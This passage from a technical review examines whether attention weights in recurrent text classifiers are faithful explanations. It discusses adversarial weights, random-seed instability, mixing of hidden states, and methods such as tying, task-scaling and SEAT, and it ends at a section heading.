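$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 3.85$$

Swapping the first two weights also gives 3.85, even though the divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.46, out of a maximum of 0.69. Any other split of 0.95 between the first two states would give the same total, but changing the third state's weight from 0.05 would change it. With weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the total falls to 1.3 and the probability of the label falls from 0.98 to 0.79.

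The example also shows a weakness of the shuffling test. A random shuffle puts the weight of 0.9 on the third state one time in three. The other two-thirds of shuffles don't change the output, so the median change is 0, even though the output depends on the third weight. A small median means that most rearrangements make little difference, but some may still change the output a lot.

The dimension count shows that alternative weights exist, but how different they can be depends on the scores. Suppose one word in a discharge summary has a score of 10 and a weight of 0.6, and all the other words have a score of −3. The total is 4.8, and only weights that keep 0.6 on that word can match it. The other 0.4 can go anywhere, so the divergence can reach at most 0.4 times the maximum, or about 0.28. The set of matching weights has as many dimensions as it would for any text of the same length, but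 all of them give the same word the most weight. This is probably why the search had so little success on summaries with a diabetes diagnosis.

At the other extreme, the states may all have similar scores. The total is a weighted average of the scores, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. If all the scores in a review are between 3.5 and 4.5, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.971 and 0.989. According to Bibal and colleagues, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that in attention models of this kind all the words had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

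When a prediction is confident, even more sets of weights can produce the same answer. The review that complained of a "waste of time" had an output of 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.01, any output from 0 to 0.02 counted as the same. Every set of weights with a total below about −3.9 gives an output in that range, so the search doesn't have to match the original total.

Some of the alternative weights are also less strange than they sound. Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the adversarial weights fall on another occurrence of the correct word. In one example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The shift is unsurprising, since the states at the two occurrences of "garden" are likely to be similar. Which occurrence gets the weight still matters to someone who wants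 to know whether the model answered from the sentence about Sandra or the one about John.

### Are freely chosen weights a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to these experiments. One was that a model can't set its attention weights freely, because the same scoring network produces them for every text. Training adjusts that network together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from the network and searched for new ones separately for each text. The search could therefore use an unrelated solution for each of the 4,356 reviews in their IMDB test set, and there may be no single scoring network that would produce them all. To put most of its weight on "was" in one review, a real model would have to give a high score to similar states wherever they occur, including in reviews where they would lead to the wrong label.

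The other objection was that attention weights can be one explanation among several, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't make the explanation from the first set false.

Ju and colleagues (2021), cited by Bibal and colleagues, made a stronger version of the first objection. They argued that a model with replaced weights is no longer a trained model, so experiments on it are meaningless. This seems too strong. Changing one part of a system and watching the result is a normal way to learn what the part does, even if the system would never make that change itself. The experiment measures how much the final layer's output depends on the weights, given the hidden states the encoder produced. It doesn't show whether training could have led to a model with other weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that Jain and Wallace had not shown this.

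Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ran four tests with weights that a model had learned or that they held fixed throughout training. They used BiLSTM models with additive attention on six of the two-label tasks.

### Equal weights

The simplest test was to train each classifier with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. If this classifier does as well as the ordinary one, the task doesn't need learned attention. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive texts the model finds.

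| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Learned attention hardly helped on the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter left them out of the later tests, but they kept SST as a borderline case. They argued that if a task doesn't need attention, finding other weights that work equally well is no evidence against attention as an explanation.

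The result narrows the dispute, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a news classifier. The classifier still produces attention weights that a program can draw as a convincing heatmap. Developers can use the equal-weights test to identify when that heatmap is likely to mean little. However, a small loss in performance with equal weights doesn't prove that the weights were irrelevant in the ordinary model. The equal-weights classifier could adapt its encoder during training, while the ordinary classifier might do badly if someone made its weights equal after training.

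Alternative weights that give the same answer may also be unusually easy to find in text classification. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that equal weights make translation much worse, whereas random weights barely affect text classification. A translation decoder needs different source words at each step, and a plain average can't single them out. A review classifier makes only one decision, often from evidence spread over the whole text.

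### Training again with another random seed

We can't call adversarial weights surprisingly different without knowing how much weights normally differ between models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier with eight random seeds and compared the resulting attention weights.

On SST, the weights varied little from seed to seed, so an adversarial set that differs greatly goes beyond that variation. But on Diabetes, changing the seed alone produced widely different weights for summaries without the diagnosis, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less impressive.

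This answers one argument against attention but raises another. If a new seed changes the heatmap but not the label, it isn't clear what a reader has learned from either heatmap. Madhyastha and Jain (Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain who worked with Wallace) studied this problem in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019). They trained BiLSTM and convolutional classifiers with ten different seeds, and in some experiments 100, keeping all other settings the same.

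One of their measures compares the 20% of words with the largest weights in two models. If $A$ and $B$ are the two groups of words, the Jaccard distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two models each highlight ten words and share six, their distance is 1 − 6/14, or 57%. Madhyastha and Jain report that on average 40–60% of the most important items differed between seeds. The BiLSTM models were somewhat less stable than the convolutional ones. Diabetes was the least stable task and SST among the most stable, which agrees with the results from the eight seeds. In one example, two models gave the same correct label with high confidence but attended to completely different words.

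Gradient importance and LIME explanations varied between seeds in much the same way as attention, which suggests that the models themselves differed. Two classifiers can reach the same label from different words, and each heatmap might then be faithful to its own model. The instability therefore doesn't show that attention weights are unfaithful, but it makes a heatmap from one trained model poor evidence about the task in general, such as which words in a hospital note indicate a disease.

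Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by averaging a model's learned parameters over all its training updates and restarting each pass through the data from that average. In one experiment, this cut the difference in attention weights between models trained with different seeds by about 60%, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. But more similar heatmaps aren't necessarily more faithful, and Madhyastha and Jain did not test whether theirs were.

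### An adversary trained as a whole model

The most direct reply to the adversarial search was to train a complete model to do what the search had done. Wiegreffe and Pinter began with an ordinary classifier $b$ and trained a second one, $a$, with the loss

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term rewards the adversary for matching the original's outputs, and the second for having different attention weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence but has no upper bound, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts. The adversary uses the same encoder, scoring network and final layer for all texts, so it can't be fitted separately to each review.

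The table shows the adversaries with the best F1 scores among those whose weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter picked them by their scores on the test texts, so the F1 figures may be slightly too high.

| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Mean change in output | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
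| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The adversaries had substantially different attention weights from the original models but classified the texts about as well, and their outputs were very close to the originals'. On IMDb, the outputs of a model trained only to imitate the original, with $\lambda$ set to zero, still differed from the original's by 0.011 on average, so changing the attention weights added only 0.003 to the difference.

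Larger values of $\lambda$ pushed the weights further. On IMDb, the divergence reached 0.691, almost the maximum, while F1 fell only to 0.888, still above the 0.879 of the classifier with equal weights. On Diabetes, an equally extreme adversary scored 0.645, well below the 0.706 for equal weights. A model can therefore classify film reviews with its attention almost entirely on other positions, but this is harder when the evidence is in a few words.

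Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that these results partly support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. But they found that the separate searches had made it look much easier than it is, because for the same divergence those searches disturbed the output much less than a whole model did. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the separate search put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that alternative weights exist but aren't necessarily as common as others had claimed.

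The trained adversary answers the objection that nobody had shown a real model with such weights, but its encoder is also new, so the state at "was" may contain evidence that the original encoder kept in other states. The different weights could then faithfully describe a different computation. Jain and Wallace's search keeps the original hidden states but uses weights that the model might never produce. Neither experiment alone shows that the original model could have reached its answer with different weights in its normal operation.

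Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined what the adversaries' weights fall on. They trained adversaries with the same loss on seven two-label tasks. On AG News, the divergence reached 0.664 with 96% accuracy, as expected for a task that hardly needs attention. They then measured the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, or how much knowing a state reduces uncertainty about the output.

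To do this, they sorted the states of each text by attention weight. They grouped the top-ranked states from all the texts, then the second-ranked, and so on, and estimated each group's mutual information with the output. In the ordinary BiLSTM models with additive attention, the ranking by weight closely matched the ranking by mutual information, with an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.92. In the adversaries, the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. Although the adversaries' weights were very different from the original ones, the largest still fell, on average, on the states with the most information about the output.

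This fits the possibility that the adversary's weights describe its own computation. The encoder may have put the evidence in new positions, or several states may have contained it all along. However, Wen and colleagues measured information by rank across a collection of texts, so their result doesn't show that the largest weight in any particular text is on the most informative state. An informative state also may not have caused the output.

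Wen and colleagues tried the same training on question answering and inference but could not produce adversaries with different weights. This doesn't prove that no such adversaries exist, especially since searching for alternative weights one text at a time had found them on these tasks. But the tasks may be harder for a single scoring network, which has to find the relevant words for a different question each time. The failure is therefore some evidence that the second premise holds better when the model has to pick out particular words.

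### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that if adversarial weights were as good an explanation as the original ones, they should be equally useful to another model. They built a word-level model, a classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours and averages the results using attention weights supplied from outside. The weights stayed fixed during training and testing. The table gives the word-level model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

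| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The word-level model's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights from the original BiLSTM helped the word-level model on every task, and slightly more than the attention weights it learned itself. On IMDb, the adversary's weights reduced F1 from 0.905 to 0.700, not much better than the 0.665 from labeling every review positive. These weights came from a stronger adversary than the one in the earlier table, with a divergence of 0.615 instead of 0.405. The comparison therefore shows how much very different weights can reduce performance, and weights closer to the original might reduce it less.

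On Anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the imbalance between positive and negative cases and to the small number of telling words in positive summaries, which make the learned weights hard to replace. The Anemia adversary had stayed somewhat closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58. On Diabetes, the adversary's weights did better than equal weights, probably because averaging 1,858 words equally dilutes the few that matter.

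The test is good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary. They tend to be higher on words that are informative on their own, even for a model with a different design. But the gains over the word-level model's own attention were small (0.007 on SST). Madhyastha and Jain found that changing the seed moved the accuracy of similar SST models by about 1 percentage point, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

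A word can also be informative without being what the BiLSTM used. The guided model learns its own connection between words and labels, so its success shows only that the highlighted words could support the prediction. Likewise, the adversary's weights may accurately record which hidden states it used, even though they are useless to the guided model. The adversary's BiLSTM classified reviews well because the states it attended to could contain evidence from other words, while the guided model receives only the word at each position.

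### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the negative label. Their argument assumes that a prediction has only one correct explanation, but a review can contain two equally negative sentences. Highlighting only one of them is incomplete, but it doesn't misrepresent the evidence. In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 1, the first two states are equally good reasons for the answer, and it would be odd to reject the first because the second would have led to the same answer.

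However, readers who see a dark "waste" and a pale "was" in a heatmap usually draw the stronger conclusion that the model used "waste" rather than "was". If moving the weight from one to the other leaves the output at 0.01, the difference between their weights doesn't affect the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection defends the claim that "waste" was one sufficient source of evidence, but not the claim that the prediction depended on the weight being there.

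They recognised this distinction. They argued that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that others exist, and people should judge how convincing it is. If it has to show how inputs lead to outputs, they accepted that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement and that trying different weights is a useful way to test it. Bibal and colleagues report a similar diagnosis from Jacovi and Goldberg, in which one side of the dispute was asking whether similar predictions come with similar explanations, and the other was asking whether a real model would behave that way.

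On this reading, Jain and Wallace showed that the output of many text classifiers barely depends on how the weights are distributed over the hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights still contain information about which words matter, that a single model can vary them less than separate searches suggested, and that the answer varies by task. These findings are compatible because learned weights can be a good guide to relevant words even when they don't indicate well what the model would have predicted under other weights.

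For someone checking a model for bias, the second failing is more serious. A heatmap that leaves out one of several sufficient reasons can hide the one that matters, such as a word that reveals a person's race. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whose work Bibal and colleagues describe, found that attention weights can be made to misrepresent what a model uses.

### Changing attention and nothing else

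A philosophical objection applies to both sides. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) starts from the interventionist account of causation, which holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The change has to be surgical, meaning that it must not affect the outcome by any other route. For example, to find out whether a barometer causes storms, one would have to move its needle without changing the air pressure.

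Grimsley and colleagues argued that nobody can intervene on attention in this way, because its effect on the output can't be isolated from the rest of the network. They concluded that "attention weights alone cannot be used as causal explanation for model behavior". They suggested looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones, which show why a result follows from a system's structure. The $T-2$ argument is arguably an example, since it shows why outputs are stable without tracing the cause of any single prediction.

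If the attention weights can't be changed in isolation, the objection also weakens the case against attention as an explanation, because shuffling the weights couldn't show that they have no causal role, just as a heatmap couldn't show that they have one.

But the objection seems too strong for these classifiers. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and left every hidden state unchanged. This breaks the weights' normal dependence on the states, but an interventionist test is supposed to do that, just as moving the barometer's needle by hand breaks its normal connection to the air pressure.

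The objection is stronger against claims about a single weight or word. The weights must sum to 1, so no experiment can change just one of them. The effect of a change also depends on the states. Moving 0.85 of the weight from the first state to the second doesn't change the total when their scores are both 4, but moving it to a state with a score of 1 lowers the total by 2.55. The word "alone" in the conclusion is justified because someone who knows the weights but not what the states contribute can't tell which changes would have mattered.

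Later researchers have mostly responded with more interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from the adversarial results that seeing one attention pattern doesn't prove it was necessary, so researchers need to change a model's components directly and observe the effect.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) describes such an experiment on models that answer questions about images and can go through extra internal steps before answering. The researchers selected questions that the models got right only with those steps. They then removed the steps and changed how attention was distributed over the image while the models answered, keeping the image's total share of attention the same. This restored some of the correct answers, so the distribution of attention did affect the output in these models. But even what the paper calls oracle attention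 recovered only 49–60% of the correct answers, so the rest of the benefit must have come from something other than where the models attended as they answered.

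## Whether a weight on a position is a weight on the word there

The third premise is that a hidden state mainly holds information about the word at its position. In a recurrent encoder, every state also takes in information from other words, which researchers call contextualisation. With enough contextualisation, a heatmap can highlight the wrong words even when the weights describe the states correctly.

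### From position weights to word weights

A simple linear encoder shows the effect. Suppose a text has three words with vectors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and each hidden state is half its own word and a quarter each of the other two, so that

$$h_3 = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3$$

If the attention weights on the three positions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the context vector is

$$c = 0.1\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 + 0.8\,h_3 = 0.275\,x_1 + 0.275\,x_2 + 0.45\,x_3$$

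A heatmap would show the third word with eight times the weight of either of the others, but its share of the context vector is only about 1.6 times theirs. In general, if $m_{ij}$ is the share of word $j$ in state $i$, the weight on the word itself is

$$\omega_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, m_{ij}$$

For this encoder, $\omega_j = 0.25 + 0.25\,\alpha_j$. Even if attention put all its weight on one position, the word there would count only twice as much as each of the others.

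The words keep the same ranking here because the mixing is even, but uneven mixing can change it. Suppose the first and third states hold only their own words, while the second is 80% the first word and 20% its own. Position weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 then become word weights of 0.58, 0.12 and 0.30. The second word would be the darkest in the heatmap, although it contributes the least.

Mixing also means that erasing a state can leave some of the weight on its word. In the first example, erasing the third state and rescaling the other two weights to 0.5 each reduces the third word's weight from 0.45 to 0.25, because the other two states still contain some of that word.

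A real LSTM has gates and squashing functions, so it has no fixed table of shares. The closest equivalent is the gradient importance that Jain and Wallace measured, which is how fast the output changes with each word while the attention weights stay fixed. In the linear example, that gradient is proportional to $\omega_j$ times the score the final layer gives to the word's own vector. Attention and gradients can therefore disagree either because of mixing or because some words have larger scores than others.

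### Encoders that mix less

Jain and Wallace removed the first cause by training models whose encoder processes each word separately. The table compares these models with the BiLSTM models on the mean Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients.

| Task | BiLSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
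| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

On IMDB, attention and gradients now rank about 83% of word pairs in the same order, up from 68% with the BiLSTM. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out importance also rose, by about 0.375 on average across tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM models did worse because they compute attention from states that any word may have influenced, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

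The higher correlations partly follow from the design. Without mixing, each word's attention weight is a factor in that word's gradient, so weights and gradients should rank words similarly, as Jain and Wallace expected. The comparison confirms that the third premise holds for such an encoder, but it doesn't measure how much a BiLSTM mixes. The two encoders also belong to different trained models, which performed about equally well on text classification. The models without mixing were markedly worse at answering questions, so the high correlation for bAbI comes from a weaker model.

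In a different experiment, Serrano and Smith compared encoders by erasing attention weights until the predicted label changed. The recurrent encoders read the whole text, while the convolutional ones combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side. With a single attention layer over all the words, the label changed after far fewer erasures in the convolutional models than in the recurrent ones, and after fewer still in models with no encoder. They concluded that the recurrent encoder spreads evidence from a few informative words over many states. The difference was much smaller in the hierarchical models, probably because those attend to only a few sentences, and a sentence's immediate neighbours can make up much of the document.

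The label may also have changed early in the models without an encoder because their decisions were more fragile. Erasing states in random order changed the label sooner than before too, and Serrano and Smith took this as a sign of fragility. But fragility alone would not explain why attention also became about as good as gradients at ranking states in these models, so less mixing probably accounts for at least part of the result.

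Removing the encoder reduces accuracy, as the table shows for the models with one attention layer.

| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| IMDB | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Amazon | 56.6% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| Yelp | 62.3% | 60.7% | 58.2% |

The convolutional models lost between 0.9 and 2.4 points, and those without an encoder lost between 3.2 and 6.4.

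Serrano and Smith erased states, so their experiment doesn't directly test the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed words from the input. They ranked the words by attention weight times its gradient and removed them from the top until the predicted label changed. Averaged over five datasets, they had to remove 44% of the words with an LSTM encoder, 27% with a convolutional one and 17% with one that processes each word separately. When they ranked words by attention weight alone, the figures were 56%, 45% and 41%. The encoders fall in the same order as in the erasure experiment, though the models' fragility may again explain some of the gap.

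### Translation weights that are one word off

The clearest sign of mixing comes from translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of several recurrent translation models with alignments from fast-align, a conventional alignment program. In their German–English example, every alignment point appeared to be off by one position. On two measures of agreement with fast-align, the German–English model scored 14.9% and 16.0%, compared with 77.2% and 63.2% for English–German and 78.0% and 63.3% for Czech–English.

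Koehn and Knowles called the German–English result an outlier. The language pair is probably not the cause, since the better of the two German–English translators that Ghader and Monz tested had weights fairly close to human alignments. A shift of this kind can arise because nothing in the training objective determines where the encoder stores a word. If an encoder moved the content of every state one place to the right, the weights would move too, because the model scores states by their content. The weighted average, the translation and the loss would all stay the same. A word's information normally stays near its own position because recurrent networks represent recent input best, but this tendency isn't strong enough to rule out a shift of one word.

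A model whose attention weights are shifted away from the relevant words could pass every test that erases or replaces weights, because the largest weight could still be on the state that mattered most. Only a comparison with the input words would reveal the shift. A consistent shift is easy to see in a translation grid because people know which words correspond. Readers have no such check for a review classifier, so if the weight for "dull" fell on "film", the model would seem to have relied on an odd word.

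### Informative states and influential words

The distinction between states and words helps to reconcile two findings about BiLSTM models. Wen and colleagues compared attention weights with mutual information for three encoders, each paired with additive, dot-product and deep attention. Deep attention scores each state with a stack of layers. The average weighted Kendall correlations were 0.80 for additive, 0.74 for deep and 0.45 for dot-product attention.

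The highest correlation was 0.92, for a BiLSTM with additive attention, followed by 0.88 for a convolutional encoder with additive attention. If the overall averages count all three encoders equally, the encoder that processes each word separately must have scored about 0.60 with additive attention. Jain and Wallace found the reverse order, with the encoder that processes words separately doing better. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because Wen and colleagues' measure gives more importance to the top ranks. But the results are compatible if a BiLSTM's weights identify informative states well while those states describe individual words poorly. Wen and colleagues note that a full explanation would also have to connect the states to the input.

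They also tested whether the encoder moves information to the positions that get the most attention. When they fixed the attention scores and trained the BiLSTM and the final layer from scratch, the correlation fell on every task, by between 0.07 on SNLI and 1.70 on the easiest bAbI questions. When they fixed the states and retrained only the attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. Attention therefore seems to find informative states rather than create them. The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper describes the fixed scores as a constant. If every position had the same score, the encoder had no reason to move information to one position over another.

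The match between weights and information was worst when the weights were nearly equal. To make the weights less equal, Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and can be set to favour the largest ones more strongly. The correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 settings. Sharper weights don't undo mixing, though. In the linear example, even when a single position has a weight of 1, half of the context vector still comes from the other two words.

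### Making hidden states less alike

Several researchers have tried to repair attention by changing how the model learns. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, started from the observation that an LSTM's hidden states are often very similar to one another. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states:

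$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

The states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) point in nearly the same direction and have a conicity of 0.995, compared with 0.71 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). High similarity between states is one reason shuffling the weights often changes the output little.

Mohankumar and colleagues proposed two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM keeps each new state at right angles to the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary cell but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the training loss. Adjusting $\lambda$ trades diversity against accuracy, which the strict constraint in the Orthogonal LSTM does not allow.

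Mohankumar and colleagues tested both models on 12 datasets covering text classification, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. They report that the models were about as accurate as ordinary LSTMs, that their attention weights agreed better with gradients, and that reordering the weights changed their outputs. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) adds that conicity was much lower in both models, and that the phrases extracted as explanations from the Diversity LSTM were shorter and received more of the attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that erasing states also changed the model's decisions more easily.

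These are mostly tests of faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues also judged plausibility by how well the weights matched a human's interpretation of the prediction. They had found that ordinary attention often favoured unimportant words such as punctuation, and they reported that the new models' weights were easier for people to understand.

Making states differ from one another doesn't ensure that each word stays in its own state. Conicity doesn't depend on the order of the states, so shifting every state by one position would leave it unchanged. The penalty mainly helps with the second premise, because the output is more sensitive to the weights when the states differ. The better agreement with gradients suggests that it also helps with the third, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

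### Keeping each word in its own state

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed the third premise more directly. They argued that a classifier only has to produce the right label, so its encoder has no reason to preserve the word at each position. They tried four changes to a BiLSTM with one layer:

- Concatenation joins the word's own vector $e_t$ to its hidden state.
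- A residual connection adds the word's vector to the hidden state.
- Tying adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the two vectors.
- Masking hides 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them from the hidden states, alongside the main task.

The tying penalty, averaged over the $T$ words of a text, is

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|^2$$

where $\delta$ sets its strength. The table shows F1 scores with additive attention, averaged over five runs, and in brackets how many points the score fell when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained model's attention weights.

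| Task | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

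Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, and masking by at most 2.7. Both made the models depend much more on where the weights fell. This supports the second premise for the repaired models, but two other measurements are more informative about the third.

One measure was the mutual information between each word's vector and the hidden state at its position. For the most frequent words on IMDB, it rose from 2.46 in the ordinary model to 5.19 with tying and 3.73 with masking. The hidden states had therefore kept more information about the words at their positions.

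Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the final layer by itself. In the ordinary models, even the states at neutral words often gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. On AG News, a single state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89, and tying reduced this to 0.62. A neutral word in a two-label task should give about 0.5, so the drop means that fewer states carried evidence from elsewhere in the text.

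The simpler changes show why both measurements matter. The residual connection raised mutual information on IMDB to 5.00, almost as much as tying did. But concatenation, which performed similarly to the residual connection, left the effect of shuffling almost unchanged on four of the five tasks. Adding a word to its own state doesn't remove information about the other words. Tying works better, probably because it also penalises the model for storing anything else in that state.

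The benefits were less consistent in deeper models. With three LSTM layers, shuffling the ordinary IMDB model's weights reduced F1 by only 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 for one layer. The tied model's drop was 21.3 points with three layers, about half its drop with one. Each added layer lets the encoder mix words further, but Tutek and Šnajder considered these results far from conclusive.

They also used "faithful" more loosely than later writers, to mean that attention falls on words a human would consider relevant to the decision, which is closer to plausibility. Most of their datasets had no human annotations of relevant words, so their experiments measured neither faithfulness nor plausibility directly. They recommended tying or masking to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but did not claim that either was sufficient.

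### Scaling each state by its word

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and added a number for each word in the vocabulary. The context vector becomes

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

where $s_{x_i}$ depends only on which word is at position $i$, not on its context. They called this task-scaling. In the simplest version, the model learns one number $u$ per word, multiplies the word's vector by it and adds up the entries. A second version learns a separate weight for each entry, and a third applies a small convolutional filter. The scaling gives the model a way to treat a word as important for the task wherever it occurs.

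They tested the method on five text classification datasets by removing words from the input. The table gives the average results for LSTM encoders with and without the simplest version of the method.

| Words ranked by | Label changes after removing top word, ordinary | With scaling | Words removed before label changes, ordinary | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 6.2% | 4.8% | 56% | 48% |
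| Gradient | 6.5% | 10.9% | 44% | 21% |
| Weight × gradient | 8.3% | 12.8% | 44% | 20% |

The gains from task-scaling came almost entirely from rankings that use the gradient. When the ranking used attention weights alone, removing the top word changed the label less often than it did without task-scaling. This is because state $i$ now enters the average with a factor of $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a scale of 3 has a larger factor (0.6) than a word with a weight of 0.4 and a scale of 0.5 (0.2). The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ contains $s_{x_i}$, so it accounts for the scale, but a heatmap of the attention weights leaves it out.

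Scaling did little harm to accuracy. For LSTMs with additive attention, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 on Anemia, with changes in between on the other tasks. The method helped most on long texts. When words were removed from the Anemia summaries in order of weight times gradient, it took about 220 removals on average to change the label in ordinary models, but 44 with scaling.

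Chrysostomou and Aletras judged their method only by such removals, which test faithfulness, and collected no human ratings. They reported that it found smaller groups of decisive words than leave-one-out importance, integrated gradients and another gradient method in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those other methods to the ordinary models, so the difference reflects both a better ranking and a model whose decisions may be easier to change. In fact, scaling usually improved the other methods' results too.

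### Attention that resists small changes

The fourth repair aims at stability. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, give an example in which replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed a classifier's verdict on "This film is just plain horrible" from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. The attention weights changed as well. Hu and colleagues wanted new weights $\tilde w$ that would avoid this while staying close to the original weights $w$. They trained them to minimise the average of

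$$D(y_{\tilde w}, y_w) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\| \le R} D(y_{\tilde w}, y_{\tilde w + \delta}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{top-}k}(w, \tilde w)$$

Here $y_w$ is the output with weights $w$, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. The second penalises the largest change in output that a small change $\delta$ in the weights can cause. The third encourages the $k$ most heavily weighted words to stay the same.

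On SST, adding slight noise to one word's vector changed the BiLSTM's attention weights by an average divergence of 0.027 before the repair and less than 0.0000001 after it. F1 fell only slightly on SST, from 0.809 to 0.802, and rose on the other three datasets, for example from 0.764 to 0.771 on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The new weights also did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are measures of faithfulness. Hu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the weights.

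This approach conflicts with the other repairs. Mohankumar and colleagues, like Tutek and Šnajder, wanted the output to change when the weights change, while the second term above trains the model to keep its output the same. Both aims can be reasonable if the changes differ in size, since a model's output can stay stable under a slight adjustment and still change under a complete reshuffle. But in the ideal case Hu and colleagues describe, no change to the weights, however large, would affect the output. The second premise would then fail completely.

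The method also does not correct for mixing. It keeps the same top positions as ordinary attention, so if ordinary attention gave "film" the largest weight because its state contained information from "dull", the stable version would highlight "film" more reliably.

### Repairs beyond text classification

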